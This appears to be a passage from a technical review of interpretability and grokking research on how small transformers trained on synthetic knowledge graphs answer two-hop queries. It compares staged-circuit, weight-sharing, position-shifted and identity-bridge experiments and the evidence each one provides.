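Ye and colleagues took the trend as support for a causal role, but this experiment only compares facts whose frequencies happened to differ. A fact about Ben can be a second hop only after a fact that ends in Ben, so facts about Ben tend to be second hops more often when more facts end in Ben. In a graph of this kind, the number of incoming facts accounts for about 38% of the variance in frequency. The model also gets more training in producing the bridge state for entities with many incoming facts, which could raise accuracy by improving the first lookup. Comparing different facts about the same entity would remove this confound, since Ben's city and Ben's employer share the same incoming facts.

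The trend also fits the pair-code account, in which the model learns to treat two pairs alike because they share answers. More training examples that end in Ben's city would provide more evidence that the pairs leading to Ben are interchangeable. The exclusion experiment is stronger evidence that the second-hop role matters, because Ye and colleagues changed that role deliberately.

### Two-hop examples without atomic facts

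The second lookup doesn't require training on atomic facts either. Ye and colleagues trained a model only on two-hop examples, and it still learned to answer unseen II queries, though later than a model that also saw the ID atomic facts. This was the only difference between the two models, since neither saw any OOD facts.

The model without atomic facts could learn both lookups from the answers shared by pairs such as "Ada, teacher" and "Cal, friend". Its bridge state need not be related to the token for Ben, because training never requires the model to output Ben at "teacher". Calling the state a representation of Ben then means only that it fills Ben's role in two-hop queries. The staged circuit can exist in this weaker sense even if the model cannot name Ada's teacher.

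Two-hop examples can teach the second lookup by themselves, and the exclusion experiment shows that atomic facts cannot replace those examples. Success on II queries in the standard setup therefore doesn't show that the model first learned the atomic facts and then learned to combine them. Atomic facts seem to help mainly with the first lookup, by training the state at r1.

The storage argument probably doesn't explain most of the delay, because adding the ID atomic facts to training changes the storage saving only a little. By the earlier count, memorizing requires about 3.6 times as many items as the staged circuit when training has no atomic facts, and about 4.1 times as many when it includes the ID ones. Ye and colleagues' explanation, that atomic facts narrow the search for suitable states at r1, fits better.

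### The same failure with facts written as sentences

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in models trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, as well as a friend and an enemy. The people formed two groups, and each person's friend and enemy came from their own group. Training included two-hop material about the first group but only ordinary biographies of the second.

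Karmim and colleagues tried nine kinds of additional training data for the first group, but none raised two-hop accuracy for the second group above 2%. Poor knowledge of the individual facts explains some of these failures, because some kinds of data made the models worse at one-hop questions about the second group. It can't explain the clearest case, in which a model with a Llama-style architecture correctly answered 99% of one-hop questions about the second group but only 1% of two-hop questions. The same model correctly answered 77% of two-hop questions about people in the first group who had been left out of the final round of question-answering training.

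This experiment corresponds to a test on OO queries. A person in the second group leads only to others in that group, so both hops use facts that are new to two-hop reasoning, and the test cannot separate the two hops. Karmim and colleagues measured accuracy but did not examine hidden states.

Karmim and colleagues' comparison of data formats is more specific to the second hop. Some formats named the bridge person, while others omitted the name, as a two-hop query does. With formats that always named the bridge, GPT-2's two-hop accuracy was 2%, even for the first group. With formats that omitted it, that group's accuracy rose to 54% for sentences and 71% for structured triples. They suggested that naming the bridge encourages the model to learn direct associations.

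The staged circuit offers another explanation. If a sentence names the friend before giving the friend's birthday, the model can look up the birthday from the name. It never has to look it up from an internal state, and only that would train the upper copy.

### What atomic facts teach the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues looked for direct evidence that the upper layers learn from atomic facts only how to convert an answer already found into an output. Such a simple conversion should be close to a linear map, in which one fixed matrix turns every layer-5 state into the corresponding final state.

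For each layer i, they collected pairs of hidden states at the relation's position and fitted a matrix W so that

S[8, r] ≈ W S[i, r].

They then tested W on examples they had not used to fit it, comparing predicted and actual final states by mean squared error and cosine similarity. They did this for atomic queries and for two-hop queries, where r is the second relation.

For atomic queries, the map from layer 5 to the output was almost perfectly linear. For two-hop queries, the linear fit at layer 5 was much worse, and it improved gradually over the remaining layers.

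In the test on atomic queries, W was fitted to other facts, so it contains no information about where Ben lives. If it turns S[5, city] into the final state for Oslo, then S[5, city] must already identify Oslo. This agrees with the earlier finding that the model can still recall atomic facts when attention to the entity is blocked in layers 6 to 8.

It also suggests that atomic facts alone do little to create copies in the upper layers. The same conversion works for every fact that ends in Oslo, so the upper layers don't need to learn anything about Ben.

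The poor fit for two-hop queries shows that the information needed for the answer has not yet reached r2 at layer 5. W receives only the state at r2, which at that layer contains "city" and little or nothing about Ben, so no function of that state, linear or nonlinear, could distinguish Oslo from Rome. Zhang and colleagues took the poor fit as a sign that the upper layers must combine information nonlinearly, but to test whether the second lookup is nonlinear, they would have had to give the map both S[5, r1] and S[5, r2].

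The test also shows only what the upper layers do with atomic inputs. They could hold a copy of (Ben, city, Oslo) that the model doesn't use on those inputs. According to the staged-circuit account, they do hold such copies of ID facts. The evidence that they lack copies of OOD facts comes from the failures on IO and OO queries, and from experiments that supply the missing copies.

### Training the upper layers on OOD facts

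If missing upper copies cause the failures, adding those copies should fix them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on their fully trained model by teaching OOD facts to layers 6 to 8 directly. For the OOD fact (Eve, city, Rome), the procedure was as follows:

1. They ran two-hop training examples through the model and saved layer-5 states for every entity and every relation. The state for Eve came from the position of r1 in an example with Eve as the bridge, and the state for "city" came from the position of r2.
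2. They fed this pair of states into layer 6, without running the lower layers.
3. They trained layers 6 to 8 to output Rome.

They did this for all the OOD facts over several rounds, with ordinary training in each round to keep the model from losing its other abilities. This phase took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training.

Accuracy on both IO and OO queries improved substantially. Of all the interventions, this one follows most closely from the circuit diagram, because it keeps the input format unchanged and adds only the part that is missing according to the diagram, an upper lookup from Eve and "city" to Rome.

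The result is also evidence against the layer-5 states using a separate code for each pair that leads to an entity. The saved state for Eve came from an ID pair, since it was taken from a two-hop training example, but in an OO query such as (Dan, boss, city), the model reaches Eve through an OOD pair. The new lookup can work there only if the two pairs produce similar states. The training inputs left out the head entity's position, so the upper layers did not need S[5, h] to learn the lookup. Causal tracing had already suggested that this state matters little.

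Earlier experiments had established that S[5, r1] and S[5, r2] carry the information the upper layers need, so the retraining was fairly likely to succeed. It gives the upper layers nearly the same input as an IO or OO query would, along with the right answer. Zhang and colleagues correctly note that it shows the model no two-hop examples, but it does train the step that was failing. They measured only accuracy afterwards. Causal tracing could have confirmed that the repaired queries depend on S[5, r1] as II queries do.

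### Training the upper layers on token vectors

In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers facts in the form that the lower layers normally receive. After each pass through the training data, they fed the token vectors for entities such as Ben and relations such as "city" straight into layer 5 and trained layers 5 to 8 on all the atomic facts, both ID and OOD. In a second version, they trained the lower and upper halves separately in this way and left only two-hop examples in the ordinary training data.

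| Training | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 80% | Near chance | Near chance |
| Standard, plus token vectors fed to the upper half | About 6% | Nearly 100% | About 4% |
| Two-hop examples, plus token vectors fed to each half separately | 25% | High | 15% |

In the first two rows, the standard model handles an OOD fact in the first hop but not in the second, and the modified model does the reverse. A single difficulty with OOD facts could not produce both patterns. They suggest two separate requirements: the first hop must produce a state that the upper layers can use, and the upper layers must store the second-hop fact. OO queries need both, which explains their low accuracy in every row.

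Zhang and colleagues suggested that the modified model did poorly on OI queries because it learned each atomic fact in two forms that interfered with each other. Separating the two kinds of training raised OI and OO accuracy about fourfold, as this explanation predicts, but OI accuracy stayed far below the standard model's. They did not measure hidden states in either version, so it is unclear whether the bridge states from OOD facts had failed to join those from ID facts.

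### Atomic facts shifted by one position

Venuto and Venuto changed only the training data. In an atomic fact such as (Ben, city, Oslo), the relation "city" is in the second position, but the second relation in a two-hop query is in the third. They therefore also showed the model every atomic fact with an uninformative placeholder token in front, which moves Ben to the position that r1 has in a two-hop query and "city" to the position of r2. The two-hop examples still used only ID facts.

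Their main experiments used the small graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, at φ = 12.6. With the shifted facts, OO accuracy rose after a delay and eventually reached 100%. They then changed one part of the training data at a time, and repeated most of the tests on the original graph of 2,000 entities:

| Training data | 200 entities | 2,000 entities |
|---|---|---|
| All facts also in shifted form | Full OO accuracy | OO accuracy rises later and is still incomplete when training ends |
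| Only OOD facts in shifted form | OO fails | OO fails |
| All ID facts but only some OOD facts in shifted form | Partial OO accuracy | OO fails |
| All facts in shifted form, but no two-hop examples | II and OO both fail | Not tested |

This shows that an ordinary transformer can answer OO queries without training on any two-hop examples that use OOD facts. Wang and colleagues had attributed the failure to the architecture, which cannot share memory between layers. The architecture does require a second copy, but these results suggest that the model can learn one from suitable training data.

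It is less clear why the method works. The shift changes Ben's position, but Ben is still an input token at layer 0. The lower layers could therefore find Oslo as they do for any atomic fact, and the upper layers would learn nothing new. The second row of the table fits this reasoning, since putting only the OOD facts in shifted form was not enough.

Venuto and Venuto proposed that the ID facts link the new form to the two-hop examples. The circuit suggests how this might happen. The shifted fact about Ben's city and the query (Ada, teacher, city) have the same answer and the same token in the third position. The model could save storage by giving Ben the same layer-5 state in both cases and using a single lookup in the upper layers. If it learned to handle all shifted facts this way, the OOD facts would also pass through the upper layers, which would then store a copy of them.

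If this explanation is correct, blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 should do little harm to the model's recall of ordinary atomic facts but prevent it from answering shifted ones. Nobody has tested this. Venuto and Venuto reported only accuracy, so their results do not show that the model answers OO queries through the staged circuit.

The experiment with some of the OOD facts could further test whether the upper layers store facts one by one. If they do, the model should succeed on exactly those OO queries whose second-hop fact appeared in shifted form. Partial accuracy on the small graph is consistent with this, but Venuto and Venuto did not report results separately for facts with and without the shifted form. The small graph also has only about 200 OO queries.

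The complete failure on the larger graph is harder to explain, because the OOD facts that did appear in shifted form should still have worked. Training may have been too short, since even the model with all the shifted facts had not reached full accuracy by the end. Venuto and Venuto also considered this possibility.

### Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers

If the staged-circuit account is right, a model whose upper layers reuse the weights of its lower layers should be able to answer IO and OO queries, because it needs only one copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues gave the first four and last four layers the same weights and reported only accuracy, which rose on OO queries, though much more slowly than on II queries. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model and reported 97% accuracy on IO queries and 84% on OO queries, although their appendix puts OO accuracy at about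 60%. According to *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), such successes depend on frequent two-hop examples, and an eight-layer transformer with the same amount of computation but without shared weights fails. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their analysis of the hidden states. Under the logit lens, the second lookup still began in layer 6. The layer-5 bridge state had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the state one layer after the same entity enters as a token, compared with about zero in the standard model. The upper layers thus received the bridge entity in nearly the form that the shared weights had learned to use for input tokens. This is better evidence for the explanation than accuracy alone, but they did not repeat the transplants or the attention blocking on this model. Shared weights also do not guarantee success. In *DiscoLoop*, a plain looped transformer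 did its composition in the second loop, as intended, but remained far from perfect on OOD facts.

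## Generalization without the staged circuit, and the circuit without grokking

A transformer that reuses its weights can learn to answer OO queries, so experimenters can check whether the bridge entity becomes readable at the same time as the answers become correct. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, from the University of Texas at Dallas, makes this comparison for several training sets. Other work obtained correct two-hop answers from a one-layer model, which has too few layers for a staged circuit.

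### The bridge entity appears before the answer

The Dallas team used the same kind of graph as Wang and colleagues, with φ set to 18. They applied the logit lens to every layer and counted the bridge as found when a decoded state matched the right entity. On OO queries such as (Dan, boss, city), they saw three stages:

1. Accuracy on the training data levelled off at about 100,000 steps.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, the right bridge entity, here Eve, began to appear consistently in the intermediate layers.
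3. The model learned to get from Eve to Rome, and its accuracy became stable after 1 million steps.

Most of the delay therefore came after the bridge was readable. A model with shared weights needs only one copy of (Eve, city, Rome), so a missing second copy cannot explain this delay. More likely, the internal state for Eve first had to become similar enough to her input vector for the model to apply the stored fact. Zhang and colleagues measured high similarity in their own weight-sharing model, which fits this explanation.

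These stages describe a late rise in OO accuracy, whereas Wang and colleagues traced a late rise in II accuracy.

### The same path without the long delay

The Dallas team then added two-hop examples that used the OOD facts from the test queries. Some followed (Dan, boss, Eve) with an ID fact about Eve, and others used an ID fact to reach Eve, followed by (Eve, city, Rome). No added example combined two OOD facts, so (Dan, boss, city) was still new to the model.

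With these additions, every correct answer to an OO query came with a readable bridge after only 300,000 steps. The team concluded that grokked and non-grokked models follow the same reasoning paths. They think training establishes the path early for ID facts, and grokking gradually extends it to OOD facts.

The experiment is good evidence that a readable bridge doesn't require a long delay. It also counts against Wang and colleagues' claim that transformers learn implicit reasoning only through grokking, although their model at φ = 18 had already generalized to II queries with hardly any delay.

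The evidence that the paths are identical is weaker. The lens shows that Eve is readable in both models, but the team did not replace any hidden states to test whether the answers depend on her. Eve could be readable in both models even if they get from her to Rome in different ways.

The choice of models also limits the comparison. The non-grokked model had seen every relevant OOD fact in two-hop examples, so its OO test queries were much like ordinary II queries. Wang and colleagues instead compared a model that had memorized its two-hop answers but not yet generalized with the same model later in training. The Dallas result doesn't contradict their finding that the answers to the same training examples came to depend on S[5, r1].

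Shared weights may also make the path easier to form, since the model doesn't have to learn the second lookup separately. The Dallas team acknowledged that their findings may not apply to ordinary transformers.

### A late rise without a readable bridge

In another run, the team added only the examples that used OOD facts as second hops. OO accuracy again rose long after training accuracy had levelled off, but when the model answered correctly, the bridge could not be read from its intermediate layers. The team called this "fake" grokking.

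This shows that a late rise in accuracy is not evidence of a readable bridge, but the model may still have used the bridge entity to answer. In this run, too, no two-hop training example began with "Dan, boss", so the model could learn where that pair leads only from the atomic fact (Dan, boss, Eve). The graph is random, so no other fact helps predict Eve. To answer Rome reliably, the model had to use something it had learned from that atomic fact.

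The added examples had in effect turned the OO test queries into OI queries. Ordinary transformers learn to answer OI queries as the states for OOD pairs cluster with those for ID pairs that have the same bridge. The same could have happened here in a form that the logit lens cannot read. If so, the model computed the answer in stages, but it would not meet the team's definition of the circuit, which requires the bridge to be readable.

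### Teaching the trained models new facts

The team next tested whether the trained models could combine facts they had not seen during the original training. They created 2,000 new atomic facts by giving entities relations they did not already have. They then continued training the models on these facts, 8,000 of the old ID facts, and every two-hop query that combined two of those 8,000 facts, so no two-hop example used a new fact. If the 8,000 facts were a random sample, there would be about 32,000 such queries.

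A new fact could appear in either hop of a test query. If the new fact is (Ada, coach, Ben), then (Ada, coach, city) tests it in the first hop. If it is (Ben, pet, Rex), then (Ada, teacher, pet) tests it in the second.

| Added two-hop examples in original training | OO accuracy in original training | Bridge readable on OO queries | Combining new facts with old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stable after 1 million steps | Yes | New first hops work at once; new second hops fail |
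| OOD facts in both hops | High within 300,000 steps | Yes | Same as with no added examples |
| OOD facts in the second hop only | Rises late | No | Fails |

For new second hops, the first two models often found the right bridge but could not finish the query. The team reported that these models needed either another grokking phase or much more training data on the new facts and their combinations.

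The failure resembles the one in ordinary transformers, but again the cause cannot be a missing copy of the facts in the upper layers. The original training followed the same order: the bridge entity was readable long before the answers were reliable. Even with shared weights, a model that learns a fact from its input tokens cannot immediately use that fact when the entity appears only as an internal state.

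The third model learned the new atomic facts but did not combine them with old ones. Only the two models with readable bridges handled new first hops, so the lens result has some practical meaning. One possible reason is that training on a new atomic fact pushes the state at the relation towards the object's name. If the rest of the model uses states close to that form, it can use the new fact immediately. Otherwise, learning the name may not produce the state that the second hop needs. With only three kinds of training data, however, the team could not separate the effect of readability from other differences between the models.

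### Training the bridge entity to predict itself

Without two-hop training, a hidden state that leads a transformer to output Ben at "teacher" may not work as a replacement for Ben's input token. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried to connect these two forms of Ben in *Identity Bridge*, an earlier version of the paper that reported this failure. They added training examples, called identity bridges, in which the input is a bridge entity alone and the correct output is the same entity (Ben → Ben).

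The training data contained atomic facts and these identity examples, but no two-hop examples. The graph was also much more regular than the one Wang and colleagues used. Heads, bridges and tails were three separate sets of entities, and the first-hop relations were separate from the single second-hop relation. There were N heads, N tails and C first-hop relations. Each first-hop relation led to its own group of N bridges, making C × N bridges in total.

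Lin and colleagues defined the complexity of the data, C, as the number of different tails that a head can reach. At C = 1, there are N separate chains, such as Ada → Ben → Oslo, and each head, bridge and tail belongs to only one. An ordinary GPT-2-style transformer with the identity examples performed well on two-hop queries in this case, as did a transformer that started with unusually small weights and a simplified one-layer model.

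### A two-hop answer from one sum

The one-layer model gives every input token the same amount of attention. It adds the input vectors together and multiplies the result by an output matrix, with no further step. The score of a possible answer x is therefore a sum of separate contributions:

score(x | h, r1, r2) = W[h, x] + W[r1, x] + W[r2, x],

where W[s, x] is the score that input token s gives to output token x. The model has no intermediate state for Ben that a second lookup could use, so it cannot contain a staged circuit.

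The table gives one set of scores that meets all the training conditions. The scores come from a construction in Lin and colleagues' proof and are rounded for a large number of entities.

| Input token | Ben | Oslo | Each other bridge | Each other tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| teacher | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| city | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The relations mainly select a set of entities. "Teacher" favours bridges over tails, and "city" does the reverse. For the atomic query (Ada, teacher), Ben gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and every other candidate gets 0.5 or less. For (Ben, city), Oslo gets 2 and no other candidate gets more than 1. With Ben alone as the input, Ben gets 2 and Oslo gets 1, as the identity task requires.

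For the two-hop query (Ada, teacher, city), Oslo gets 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1. Ben and every other tail get 0.5, so the model answers Oslo. This result depends on the 0.5 that Ada gives directly to Oslo. If that entry were 0, Oslo would tie with all the other tails. No training example contains both Ada and Oslo, so something else must have produced this association.

### Why training links the head to the tail

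Lin and colleagues explained the association by a tendency of gradient descent towards low-rank solutions. A matrix has low rank when a few patterns, at different strengths, can produce all its rows. The argument has three steps:

1. Once the model fits its training data, further training tends to favour weights that are small for the margin by which the right answers win.
2. The score matrix W is the product of the input vectors and the output matrix. Keeping both factors small favours a W with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values.
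3. The nuclear norm is often lower when rows share a pattern than when each has a pattern of its own.

The four scores that link Ada and Ben to Ben and Oslo make this concrete. For a matrix with rows (p, q) and (u, v), the nuclear norm is

√(p² + q² + u² + v² + 2|pv − qu|).

In the table, Ada's row (1, 0.5) is half of Ben's row (2, 1), so the last term is zero and the norm is √6.25 = 2.5. If Ada gave Oslo a score of 0, her row would be (1, 0), and the norm would rise to √8, or about 2.83. The association with Oslo therefore lowers the norm, even though it adds a non-zero entry. Each chain in the data adds nearly the same amount to the norm, so with many entities this reduction dominates the total.

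The identity examples force Ben's row to have a high score for Ben as well as for Oslo. Without them, the rows could be (1, 0) for Ada and (0, 1) for Ben, which together have the minimum norm of 2. In the symmetric solution that Lin and colleagues analysed, the contributions of "teacher" and "city" would then cancel. Ada's row would decide the answer, and because it scores Ben higher than Oslo, the model would answer the two-hop query with Ben, the bridge entity.

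Lin and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm solution answers all the two-hop queries with identity examples and none without them. The first result requires a sufficiently large number of entities, and both results rely on an assumption that rules out other forms of solution. The theory does not guarantee that training reaches the minimum-norm solution. For that step, they relied on the close match between the calculated scores and those of the trained model.

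This mechanism alone was not enough for three-hop queries. The one-layer model trained on atomic facts and identity examples failed to link the first entity to the last. It succeeded when training also included two-hop examples, which strengthened the links from the first entity to the third and from the second to the fourth.

### When a head leads to several answers

At C = 1, the model can ignore the first relation, because Ada leads to only one tail. At C = 2, she might reach Oslo through her teacher and Lima through her doctor. A direct association can link Ada to both cities, but it cannot select the right one without the first relation. A model that always gives the same answer for Ada will be right on at most one of her C queries, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1/C. That is 50% at C = 2 and about 11% at C = 9, the highest value tested.

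The accuracy of the ordinary GPT-2-style model and the one-layer model fell together as C rose. Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that the one-layer model captures what the transformer does. This evidence is only indirect, since models with different mechanisms could lose accuracy in the same way.

Accuracy declined more slowly in the transformer that started with small weights and stayed above 1/C, so the model must have used the first relation. Weight decay also improved accuracy. In both cases, the states produced by a head entity and first relation became more similar to the states for the corresponding bridge entity than they did in the ordinary model.

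For C = 2, Lin and colleagues examined the small-weight model at two points in training. When it had memorized the atomic facts but could not yet answer two-hop queries, the states for head entities already aligned with their possible tails. By the time it answered correctly, the states had also aligned with the bridge entities. This suggests that the model began with a direct association and later used the bridge more. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a few samples, and they did not report transplants that would show whether the answers depended on the aligned states.

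### The same method on a denser graph

Venuto and Venuto tried the identity bridge on their graph of 200 entities and 20 relations. They kept the atomic facts, added the identity examples and removed all two-hop examples. The eight-layer transformer fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on both II and OO queries stayed at zero.

They called the experiment a conceptual adaptation, because the data differed too much for an exact replication. Their data had 20 first-hop relations, compared with a maximum of nine in the original experiments, and their second relation also varied. By Lin and colleagues' definition of complexity, the difference is even larger. Each head in the denser graph has 400 two-hop paths, which lead to about 173 different tails on average.

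Token roles also differ in the denser graph, where any entity can be a head, bridge or tail, and any relation can appear in either hop. "City" therefore cannot simply favour tails over bridges. A sum of scores also ignores word order, so it gives the same answer to "Ada, teacher, city" and "Ada, city, teacher".

The one-layer model could not even store all the atomic facts of such a graph. Suppose Ada's teacher is Ben and her friend is Cal, while Dan's teacher is Cal and his friend is Ben. For each fact, the model must score the right name above the wrong one. Adding the four inequalities gives the same total on both sides, but one side must be larger, so no scores can satisfy all four. About 95 such groups would occur by chance in the denser graph. The transformer has no such limit, but we can infer little about what it should learn there from the proof for the one-layer model.

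The negative result therefore shows that the identity bridge does not carry over easily to the kind of graph used in grokking experiments, but it doesn't refute the original result on simpler data. Venuto and Venuto also did not report a run with unusually small starting weights, which had helped at higher complexity. Their success with position-shifted facts also required two-hop examples, so it probably depended on a different mechanism.

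### Measurements that separate a staged circuit from a shortcut

The simplest shortcut is to answer from the head and second relation alone. Data in which the same pair leads to different answers can rule this out. In Wang and colleagues' graph, a model using this shortcut could reach at most about 44% accuracy on all possible two-hop queries. Their model's near-perfect accuracy on II queries therefore shows that it also uses the first relation, but not that it uses that relation to find a bridge entity.

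Another test leaves out the first relation. Lin and colleagues did this with pretrained language models fine-tuned on single facts. A prompt might ask for the city where a novel was born, omitting the step from the novel to its author. When fine-tuning corrected the answer to the full question, it usually also made that answer more likely after the incomplete prompt. This is evidence of a direct association between the novel and the city, but it doesn't show that the model used it to answer the full question. The test also fails on graphs where relations can appear in either hop, because "Ada, city" is then an ordinary question about Ada's own city.

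Transplants are more decisive if the experimenter chooses the source query carefully. Suppose Ada can reach both Oslo and Lima when the second relation is "city". Moving the state at "teacher" from her query into Dan's should produce Oslo if the state represents Ben. If it represents only Ada's general association with those cities, Lima should be about as likely. Replacing Ada's state with one for (Cal, friend), as Zhang and colleagues did, should still produce Oslo even if Cal can reach several other cities. The test should also use only combinations of source pair and second relation that were absent from training.

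Repeating the transplant at every layer of the Dallas model with no readable bridge would show whether some state carries the bridge entity in a form that the logit lens misses. A successful transplant would indicate a staged computation, while failure at every layer would suggest that no single state carries what the second hop needs. Transplants in the two models with readable bridges could test whether both use the bridge at the same stage of the computation.
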